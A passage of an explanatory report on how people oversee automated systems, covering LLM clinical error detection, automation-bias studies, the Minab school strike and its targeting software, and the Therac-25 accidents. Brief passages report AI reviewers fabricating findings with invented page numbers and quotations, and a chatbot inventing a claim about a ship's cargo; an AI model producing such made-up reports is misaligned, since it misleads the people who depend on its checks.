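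Every error planted in the hospital notes had to contradict at least two other parts of the same note. This rule makes for a fair test of reading and medical reasoning, but it also guarantees that each note contains a clue to its error. It therefore excludes errors like a stale allergy entry in an otherwise consistent file.

*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to ten types of error and to Arabic and Chinese. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) showed that the usual scores on such tests can be badly misleading. If a test contains 50 faulty notes and 50 correct ones, a model that flags all 100 finds every error, and half its flags are right. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, is 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. That looks respectable, even though the model has not distinguished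 any of the correct notes from the faulty ones.

Zhang and Beheshti counted how often a model judged both the correct and the faulty version of a note correctly. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. The models often identified the relevant sentence but gave both versions the same verdict. They had 3 to 70 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends a similar safeguard for laboratory data, testing the model on a verified version as well as an altered one, because otherwise nobody will notice if it flags everything as wrong.

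Missing information is harder still to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave reviewing models the transcript of a consultation and the clinical note meant to record it. Each note had a clean and a flawed version, and the researchers measured how often the model rated the flawed one lower, so 0.5 is chance. Across eight ways of setting up the reviewer, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was something added or changed, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was something left out.

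Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically improving the prompt did not produce usable detection. Detection improved when the model had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 25 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of complete ones. Another caught 37 percent, with 6 percent false alarms. Fox works at Composo, which evaluates AI systems, so an independent repeat would be useful. But the explanation is convincing. Unlike "is anything missing?", the question "does the note mention the penicillin reaction?" tells the model what to look for.

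In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as errors, so the weakness may be particular to machine reviewers. It matters because records often go stale when somebody fails to add an update. If the nurse never writes that Ms Marsh took amoxicillin safely, her notes contain nothing odd for a model to find.

A reviewing model can also invent problems. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes models that were asked to look for planted material in documents and returned made-up findings, with page numbers and supposed quotations. It also cites a 2025 test on 83 published papers with errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. No leading model at the time found more than 21.1 percent of the errors, and at most 6.1 percent of the errors a model reported were real. A human reviewer who checks flags like those will soon stop checking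 them, which is one route to alert fatigue.

The results were very different for a model that had a second source. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) tested a system that compares statements in a report with evidence from the X-ray. It flagged 97.7 percent of the inconsistent items and only 0.6 percent of the consistent ones. These scores are not comparable with MEDEC's, because the task was much narrower than reviewing a whole patient file and the developers had trained the system for it. Still, checking a report against the image can reveal errors that rereading the report cannot. The system might also flag a conflict if somebody had filed another patient's X-ray, but finding out whether the report or the image was wrong would take more evidence.

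### Complacency and automation bias

People have had this problem with much simpler machines. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked volunteers in a basic flight simulator to stay on course, manage the fuel and monitor the engine gauges at the same time. Automation handled engine faults but sometimes missed one, which the volunteers were supposed to catch.

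When the automation was equally reliable throughout, people caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept switching between high and low, they caught about 82 percent. People had learned to look elsewhere when the automation performed steadily. They did well when watching the gauges was their only job, so they missed faults because their attention was divided, not because they couldn't read the gauges.

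A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey separated this complacency from automation bias. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review attributed both to how people allocate limited attention. A complacent reviewer doesn't look at the income record, while one with automation bias may look at it but takes the AI's answer as a reason not to phone the employer.

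*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, describes a study done long before chatbots. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and in 10 percent of cases this led to unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. These figures are not an estimate of what happens in a clinic, because no real AI was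 involved and a tool that was wrong on 30 percent of cases after the warm-up would be a poor one.

Recent trials use real language models and find smaller effects. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the gap on them was about 28 points.

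In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy, so asking reviewers how sure they feel would be a poor way to find the cases where the AI is wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect among specialists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper divides the 38 by the 560 to report an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or already agreed with the specialist, so the chance of giving in to wrong advice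 was higher.

The most useful evidence on which errors people miss comes from a trial in a children's emergency department, described in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The trial compared ordinary discharge documents with ones that an AI model had drafted and a doctor had approved. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, so they were clearly reading them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no support in the patient's chart, but caught only 6 of the 22 cases where the model had expanded a medical abbreviation wrongly.

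An unsupported statement looks out of place to somebody who has just treated the child, but a wrong expansion is harder to notice because it appears where the right one would and reads naturally. None of the discrepancies in the trial's 117 final records, with or without AI, was seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but the trial covered only one department, and 117 cases are too few to rule out rare harm.

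Not every study finds that doctors copy AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, tested whether a classifier could tell which doctors had received a chatbot's report from the notes they wrote. The classifier did little better than chance, which is good evidence that the doctors weren't pasting in the chatbot's conclusions. The result doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong conclusion. AI advice can also improve decisions overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from the same year in which AI support improved doctors' diagnoses, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion.

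In most of these experiments, reviewers saw wrong advice alongside accurate case information. A doctor who ignored GPT-4o and read the patient's symptoms could still get the answer. A stale record removes that protection because the advice agrees with the file. Reviewers would probably catch fewer input errors than these trials suggest, and quoting an 80 percent catch rate from one of them as the rate for false records would be a mistake.

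### The effect of rare faults

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for tools in pictures that resembled airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

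Part of this is reasonable behaviour. Suppose a reviewer wonders whether an income record is false and could phone the employer to find out. If p is the share of false records, she should phone when

P(what she sees, if false) / P(what she sees, if true) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless call / cost of a missed error)

If the two costs are equal and half the records are false, the right-hand side is 1, so she should phone whenever the file looks more like a false record than a true one. If only 2 percent are false, the right-hand side rises to 49, and she needs much stronger evidence of a false record before phoning.

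However, the costs are not equal. On the council's figures, a 15-minute call costs $15 and a wrong decision costs $1,500, so the threshold falls from 49 to 0.49. She should phone even when the file looks fairly normal. But if her manager counts the calls and never hears about the missed errors, she has an incentive to act as if the threshold were 49 or higher.

In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could go back and correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses are hasty clicks. But Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported the same effect in radiologists, who missed about 30 percent of cancers when they were as rare as in ordinary screening, and 12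 percent of the same cancers when half the cases were positive.

Comparing an income figure with a payslip differs from searching a picture, so these percentages don't carry over directly to an office. The direction of the effect is still worrying. Better software in the council office cut the share of faulty cases from 5 to 2.3 percent. If that makes the reviewer less watchful, her catch rate will fall below 80 percent, and the manager will have another reason to think the check is useless.

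### When checkers rely on each other

Adding a second check often fails to make up for an unreliable first one, even though two reviewers who each catch 80 percent of faults would together miss only 4 percent if they worked independently. The political scientist Scott Sagan explained why in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear facilities.

One reason is that a single cause can defeat both safeguards, as when Ms Marsh's allergy entry misled both the software and the pharmacist. Another is what Sagan calls social shirking, where people take less care because they know somebody else is on duty. If two reviewers each ease off until they catch only 55 percent of errors, together they catch 80 percent, which one careful reviewer could catch alone at half the cost. Finally, people may respond to the extra protection by taking more risks, as drivers did with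 better brakes.

Sagan's argument is about what can go wrong, and a second checker can still help. Two reviewers who use different sources, one phoning employers and the other checking tax records, would miss far fewer false incomes than either would alone.

The 2000 study *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, by Linda Skitka and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated cockpit. The crews were just as likely to overlook a problem that the automation had failed to report, and just as likely to follow an automated instruction that conflicted with their other instruments.

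The same thing can happen between a person and a machine. The team that builds the council's software may leave out a test for old records because a reviewer will see every case. The reviewer may assume the software would warn her about an old record, as some military staff reportedly did before the strike in Minab. Each assumption is reasonable given the job titles, but together they mean that nobody checks the date. Asking both sides, in writing, which of them is responsible for catching old records takes almost no effort.

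### Accountability, time and training

Accountability can help, depending on what people are held accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, also from 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students before a simulated flight that they would have to justify their performance. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The result is encouraging, but the students spent only a short time in a laboratory and knew that somebody would look at their results.

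The evidence that extra time helps reviewers is weaker than one might expect. In the tumour-cell study, specialists gave in to wrong AI advice about as often with time pressure as without it, though their errors appeared to be larger under pressure. Parasuraman's volunteers did better when they had fewer competing tasks. Reducing a reviewer's other tasks may therefore help more than extending her deadline.

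Training has mixed results. In the crew study, teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of unreported problems they overlooked. A false record that sets off no warning is much more like an unreported problem than a wrong instruction. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but this wasn't enough to stop the planted errors from lowering their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped.

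Showing the AI's reasoning is another popular remedy. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation can expose faulty reasoning, but the reasoning behind Ms Marsh's alert was sound.

For the council, accountability for accuracy looks like the most promising of these, but it is also the hardest to arrange. A reviewer can be held accountable for her mistakes only if somebody finds them, and the council has no routine way to find the false records she missed.

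## Military targeting: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US targeting records listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. This had once been correct, but the building had been a separate, walled school for about nine years. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) describes the attack as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

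The missiles struck at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, during school hours in Iran. Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) puts the number of children at 123 or more. Reports from the spring gave higher totals, with at least 175 dead in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and over 170 in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The conflict-research group Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead,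 and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports more than 100 schoolchildren killed.

The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor. An officer from outside US Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Cohen. Members of Congress demanded its release in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

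Most of what outsiders know about the internal failures comes from unnamed officials, who may prefer to blame another office, a contractor or software. The satellite pictures and the school's website don't depend on their accounts.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school used to be part of the IRGC's naval compound. New walls and separate entrances later cut it off from the rest of the base. Accounts of the satellite images date this work to about 2016 or, in Torpey's account, to 2017 at the latest. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor.

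The IRGC base next to the school was still there, which may help explain why nobody corrected the entry. An analyst who asked whether the IRGC still had a base in Minab would have correctly answered yes. The record was out of date for only one part of the compound, which is harder to notice than the closure of a whole base.

In 2019 one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database.

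The Decoder attributes the story of the analyst's note to the Los Angeles Times, while Torpey attributes it to Bloomberg. Both probably refer to the same reporting, because The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times article mentions a spokesperson's reply to Bloomberg. The note is therefore less well confirmed than it would be by two separate reports.

Staff reviewed the building several more times, but none of them updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the February 2026 strike was seven years old, which would date it to early 2019. By then the walls had been up for about two years and the football pitch was visible in satellite images. If that figure is right, the age of the imagery does not fully explain the error. The imagery already showed a school, and the reviewers either missed it or never looked at that corner of the compound.

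Semafor's sources gave such an account in March, saying that US officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in the satellite imagery. They said a reviewer who didn't compare newer pictures with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. But the reported seven years could also be the age of the pictures at some earlier review, in which case the pictures might predate the walls. Which explanation is right affects how to prevent a repeat, because newer imagery helps only if the reviewer looks for changes in it.

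On either reading, the later reviews did not re-validate the entry, and they may have done some harm. A commander who sees that staff have reviewed an entry several times has more reason to trust it, even if the staff looked at the same old picture each time.

### MIDB and its delayed replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees the target database, MIDB (Modernized Integrated Database). It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its planned replacement, an automated system called MARS (Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder.

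The fewer people who maintain a list by hand, the more out of date it becomes. Suppose a database holds 100,000 sites, a proper review takes an hour, and an analyst works 1,700 hours a year. Twenty analysts could review every site about once in three years. Five would need almost twelve years, longer than the time between when the school's walls were built and the strike. The real numbers are secret, but the staff shortage was apparently severe. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

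Target records were bad long before anyone used AI to rank targets. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated information. The Minab entry itself is easier to blame on a lack of automation than on automation, since a simple link between two databases could have passed the analyst's note to the target list.

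MARS may help with that, but a new system that imports old entries also imports any errors in them. When reporters asked about the delay and the database's flaws, a Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson did not directly address either and pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

### The checks before the strike

The compound was what the US military calls a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance, unlike a lorry that a drone happens to spot. It would normally have gone through several checks.

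Central Command's lawyers had no grounds to object while the file described a naval base. Target vetting, an optional test of the underlying intelligence, was more likely to catch the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. According to The Decoder, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether the review included vetting.

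In the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, human reviewers would have looked over the targets again. If they saw something odd, they could ask for a computer-vision comparison of satellite images taken at different times. Semafor's military experts did not know whether anyone had requested one for Minab. Requiring somebody to suspect a change before the software looks for one is a weakness, because software that compares thousands of images is most useful for finding changes that nobody suspects.

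The reviewers reportedly had one reason for suspicion. Critical databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school.

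If this is right, someone who had been told of the problem decided to bypass the warning, which is very different from missing a note because poorly designed tools weren't linked. Better detection might then not have been enough, because a commander who dismisses a general warning about old intelligence might dismiss a similar one from newer software. A specific message that the building has a football pitch and a website would be much harder to ignore.

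The Pentagon had specialists whose job was to reduce civilian harm, but Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg, in reporting that Torpey summarises, that none of the specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Within a month the figure had reached 13,000, according to O'Connor. Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform made by the software company Palantir, supported nearly all of the US strikes.

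Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software returned it as a recommended target for the first day. That ranking might have been sensible if the site had been a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz. Building a target list, which used to take hours, took minutes. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening assault left less time for additional confirmations.

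Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence. He added that a design flaw can easily have outsized effects because software now combines so much of the intelligence.

The loss of checks is hard to attribute to a shortage of time. The 86 seconds are the gap between strikes, not the time available to check a target. The compound had probably been on a list for years, and the United States chose the day the war would begin. If one person needed 15 minutes to look up a site on public maps and compare an old satellite picture with a recent one, they could check 32 sites in an eight-hour day and 1,000 sites in about 31 working days. Ten people would need just over three days. A serious check would take longer for some sites and require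 fresh imagery for others, but the world's richest military could easily have made a first pass.

The time pressure was therefore partly self-imposed. Torpey describes an administration that demanded an overwhelming opening assault. The software made that demand easier to meet by speeding up the assembly of the list. Confirmation then became one of the slow steps left, like the 15-minute check in the council office.

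If the records are equally good, striking ten times as many targets in a day means acting on about ten times as many stale entries that day. But a slower campaign would still have reached the school eventually if the military was always going to work through the whole list of targets. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the White House that the list was mostly exhausted. Slowing down would have saved the school only if someone had used the extra time to check its entry, or if the war had ended first.

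### Cuts made for other reasons

The loss of the civilian-harm staff has little to do with software. Their numbers across the Defense Department had fallen by roughly 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20. In 2022 Lloyd Austin, then the defense secretary, approved a plan to expand this work and place specialists at the military's commands. In early 2025 the Pentagon under Hegseth, who promised a military of "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", moved to close the offices at the centre of that plan.

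Those are policy reasons. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone cut the teams because Maven had made them unnecessary, and the cuts began well before the rush of the war's first day. The cuts would have left the same gap if staff had still built target lists by hand.

Cutting nine people from the team removed a real chance of catching the error, but nobody can say how large that chance was. A civilian-harm specialist is more likely than a weapons planner to ask what else stands near a base, and the school had a website, so it would not have been hard to find. But a team of ten would have had many other duties, and commanders who bypassed warnings about old data might also have overruled the team.

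The table sets out the missed opportunities and the reasons that the reporting gives for them.

| Opportunity to catch the error | What reportedly happened | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the target database | An analyst's 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | The systems had no link | The Decoder |
| Later reviews of the site | Nobody updated the entry | Old imagery, changes that reviewers overlooked | The Decoder, Semafor |
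| Warnings about the age of the data | Senior commanders bypassed them | "Expediency" | Cohen |
| Target vetting | Unclear whether it took place | None | The Decoder |
| Civilian-harm review | No specialist looked at the site | Earlier cuts in staff | Torpey |
| Detection by the software | Some users expected Maven to flag old data, and it did not | Overreliance on AI | Torpey |

Only the last row is directly about AI. The bypassed warnings are indirectly related to AI, since Maven helped make such a large first day of strikes possible. The other failures could have happened before anyone at Central Command used Maven, and several did.

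### How far AI was to blame

In the first official account to leak, the New York Times reported in March that the military's investigation would probably blame outdated targeting information rather than AI, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. A week later, Semafor's sources, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human analyst, and that a simple internet search might have prevented the strike.

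Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg for its September 2026 investigation that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. Some of those staff expected it to flag stale records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. According to Torpey, the officials described this overreliance as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated satellite imagery.

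These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and staff then relied on software to catch errors that it did not check for. The two halves of a safety system often depend on each other in this way. Semafor's sources may be right that AI could have found the school, but this version of Maven apparently had no function for doing so. The staff's mistake is easier to understand because software that can read thousands of intelligence documents seems as though it should also detect that one of them is seven years old.

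But the evidence for overreliance is weak. It comes from anonymous officials in a single investigation, and nobody has published how many users held the false belief or whether any of them handled the Minab file. To show that the belief helped to cause the strike, the Pentagon would have to show that somebody would otherwise have checked the site. The bypassed warnings count against this, at least for the senior commanders, who can hardly have been relying on Maven to flag old data if the databases had already flagged it. Junior staff may have been relying on it.

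It is also hard to establish what the software did. Airwars (2026) reported in March that a US military spokesperson claimed there was "no way of knowing" whether a specific airstrike had used AI. The spokesperson was responding to a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent into a strike other than the one in Minab, which had killed a 20-year-old student. Bloomberg's sources evidently knew that the Minab site had passed through Maven. Still, if the military keeps no consistent record of when it uses AI, it cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without it.

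The role of the language model inside Maven is disputed too. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor reports that it had a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones like the compound. By October the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations, according to Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but changing the model would not correct the Minab entry.

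In a case that came to light the same week as Bloomberg's investigation, a chatbot used by a special operations analyst wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Torpey reports that the US military nearly boarded the ship. The AI itself invented the claim, which is a processing error. A reviewer could have caught it by comparing the answer with the intelligence the chatbot had received, but the same comparison at Minab would have found no problem.

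Time pressure and a false belief about the target can lead to a mistaken strike even without AI, as they did in 1988. That year the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, according to O'Connor.

Israel's war in Gaza is a closer comparison for the speed of human review. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, software that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. They said some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, though they understood the system to be wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify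 militants. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If Abraham's sources are right, the human check had become too short to catch most of the system's errors. Lavender's reported mistakes were largely processing errors, in which the software misclassified people, whereas in Minab a longer review of Maven's output would not have helped without fresh evidence about the building.

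### Palantir's reply and the new function

According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that other people were responsible for the data and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed a fault in the company's software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the information it puts into Maven.

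Nothing published so far contradicts Palantir's claim that its software did not malfunction, but that is a weaker defence of the software's design. Palantir sells a product that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends what to strike. It could foresee that busy users would assume the product checked the age of its inputs, and a plain notice saying that it did not would have been easy to add. It is not known whether Central Command's staff received such a notice.

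After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence. A person familiar with the work said it looks for factors that would disqualify a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. It has already caught some anomalies, according to Torpey. This supports the claim by Semafor's sources that software could have caught the error, and shows that Palantir could have built such a function earlier if its customer had asked for one. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them.

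"Some anomalies" is too vague a description to judge the new function by. One would need to know how many false entries it misses, how many correct ones it flags, and which sources it checks. If it only compares documents already in Maven, it could catch a conflict between the 2019 note and the target database once somebody links the two, but it could not find a school that no intelligence file mentions. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. That would have added an independent source and very probably caught the error at Minab.

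Even before the strike, some staff believed without good reason that Maven would warn them about old data. The new function makes that belief more reasonable, so staff will be more tempted to skip their own checks. If the function catches most stale entries but not all, the rest could reach commanders with less human scrutiny than before.

### The review that nobody ordered afterwards

After a strike, the US military carries out a battle damage assessment. The first two stages establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Staff finished these within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this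 third stage as of early July, although his sources said it would almost always follow a strike of this importance.

Sources disagree about why the third stage did not go ahead. A US official said the separate investigation replaced it because the case needed a body independent of any agency involved in the strike. One of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead together, and that the Pentagon was in "damage control". A year earlier, an assessment of this kind had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

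Neither explanation involves automation, but the delay makes the automated process harder to repair. Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while American forces were still bombing Iran. Other entries in the database may well have had the same fault as Minab's, and the people approving new strikes could not use the interviews to learn how to recognise them. Lewis thought this kind of follow-up mattered more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He said that without an assessment of the results, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

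### The legal duty to verify a target

The law of war requires attackers to check their information about a target before they strike. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 52, if in doubt, they must presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not in military use.

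Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the treaty, but most states and international lawyers treat the duty to verify as customary law, which binds even countries that have not joined the treaty. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, similarly requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

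A stale record can prevent a presumption of that kind from applying. Commanders who read that a building is a naval base have information indicating a military objective, so they do not doubt its status, even if it is a school. The reported warnings about the age of the data are therefore legally important. If commanders saw them, they had grounds for doubt, and a court would ask why they did not have the site checked again.

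In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. Torpey reports that the mission found the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". The mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

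Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission concluded the US had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. "Intentionally" here means that the missile hit the building it was aimed at, not that anybody set out to kill schoolchildren. The mission described the attackers as reckless about a substantial risk that the building was civilian. Its finding fits the account of a false record better than a stray missile would, since no check on the target list would have prevented a missile from going astray.

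The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March Trump blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, and the Defense Department declined to comment on the UN's findings.

Much of the legal argument depends on the word "feasible". The United States and many of its allies take it to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A pilot under fire can verify very little, but planners of a deliberate strike in a war their own side will start can verify much more. Software that checks a thousand sites against a public map in minutes makes more verification feasible. A commander who can use such software to choose targets will find it harder to argue that there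 was no time to check them.

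## Medicine: treatment settings, patient records and insurance reviews

Most of the checks missed at Minab were ones a person could have made. The checks missing from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, were electrical and mechanical safeguards, which its maker left out, relying on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. One programmer had written the software over several years, and it contained no AI.

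### The eight-second fault in the Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a much stronger electron beam, because equipment on a rotating turntable converted the beam into X-rays before it reached the patient. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, the patient received it directly.

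In March 1986 an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. It was a common slip, since most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and carried on. The screen then showed the right treatment and a message that the settings were "verified". Meanwhile, the software had gone through these steps:

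1. When she first reached the bottom of the screen, the software recorded that she had finished entering data.
2. One routine read the mode as X-ray, loaded the settings for a strong beam and began to adjust the machine's magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. The routine looked for edits only during the first part of that wait, because it cleared the marker that told it to keep looking.
4. The operator changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
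5. A separate routine read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The first routine finished, found data entry marked as complete, and went on to the next stage with the X-ray settings still loaded.

The operator made an input error but corrected it. The overdose came from a processing error. The software kept using a copy of the mode that had become outdated a few seconds earlier. Comparing the beam settings with the turntable position just before treatment would have exposed the conflict. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, the software did not make this comparison.

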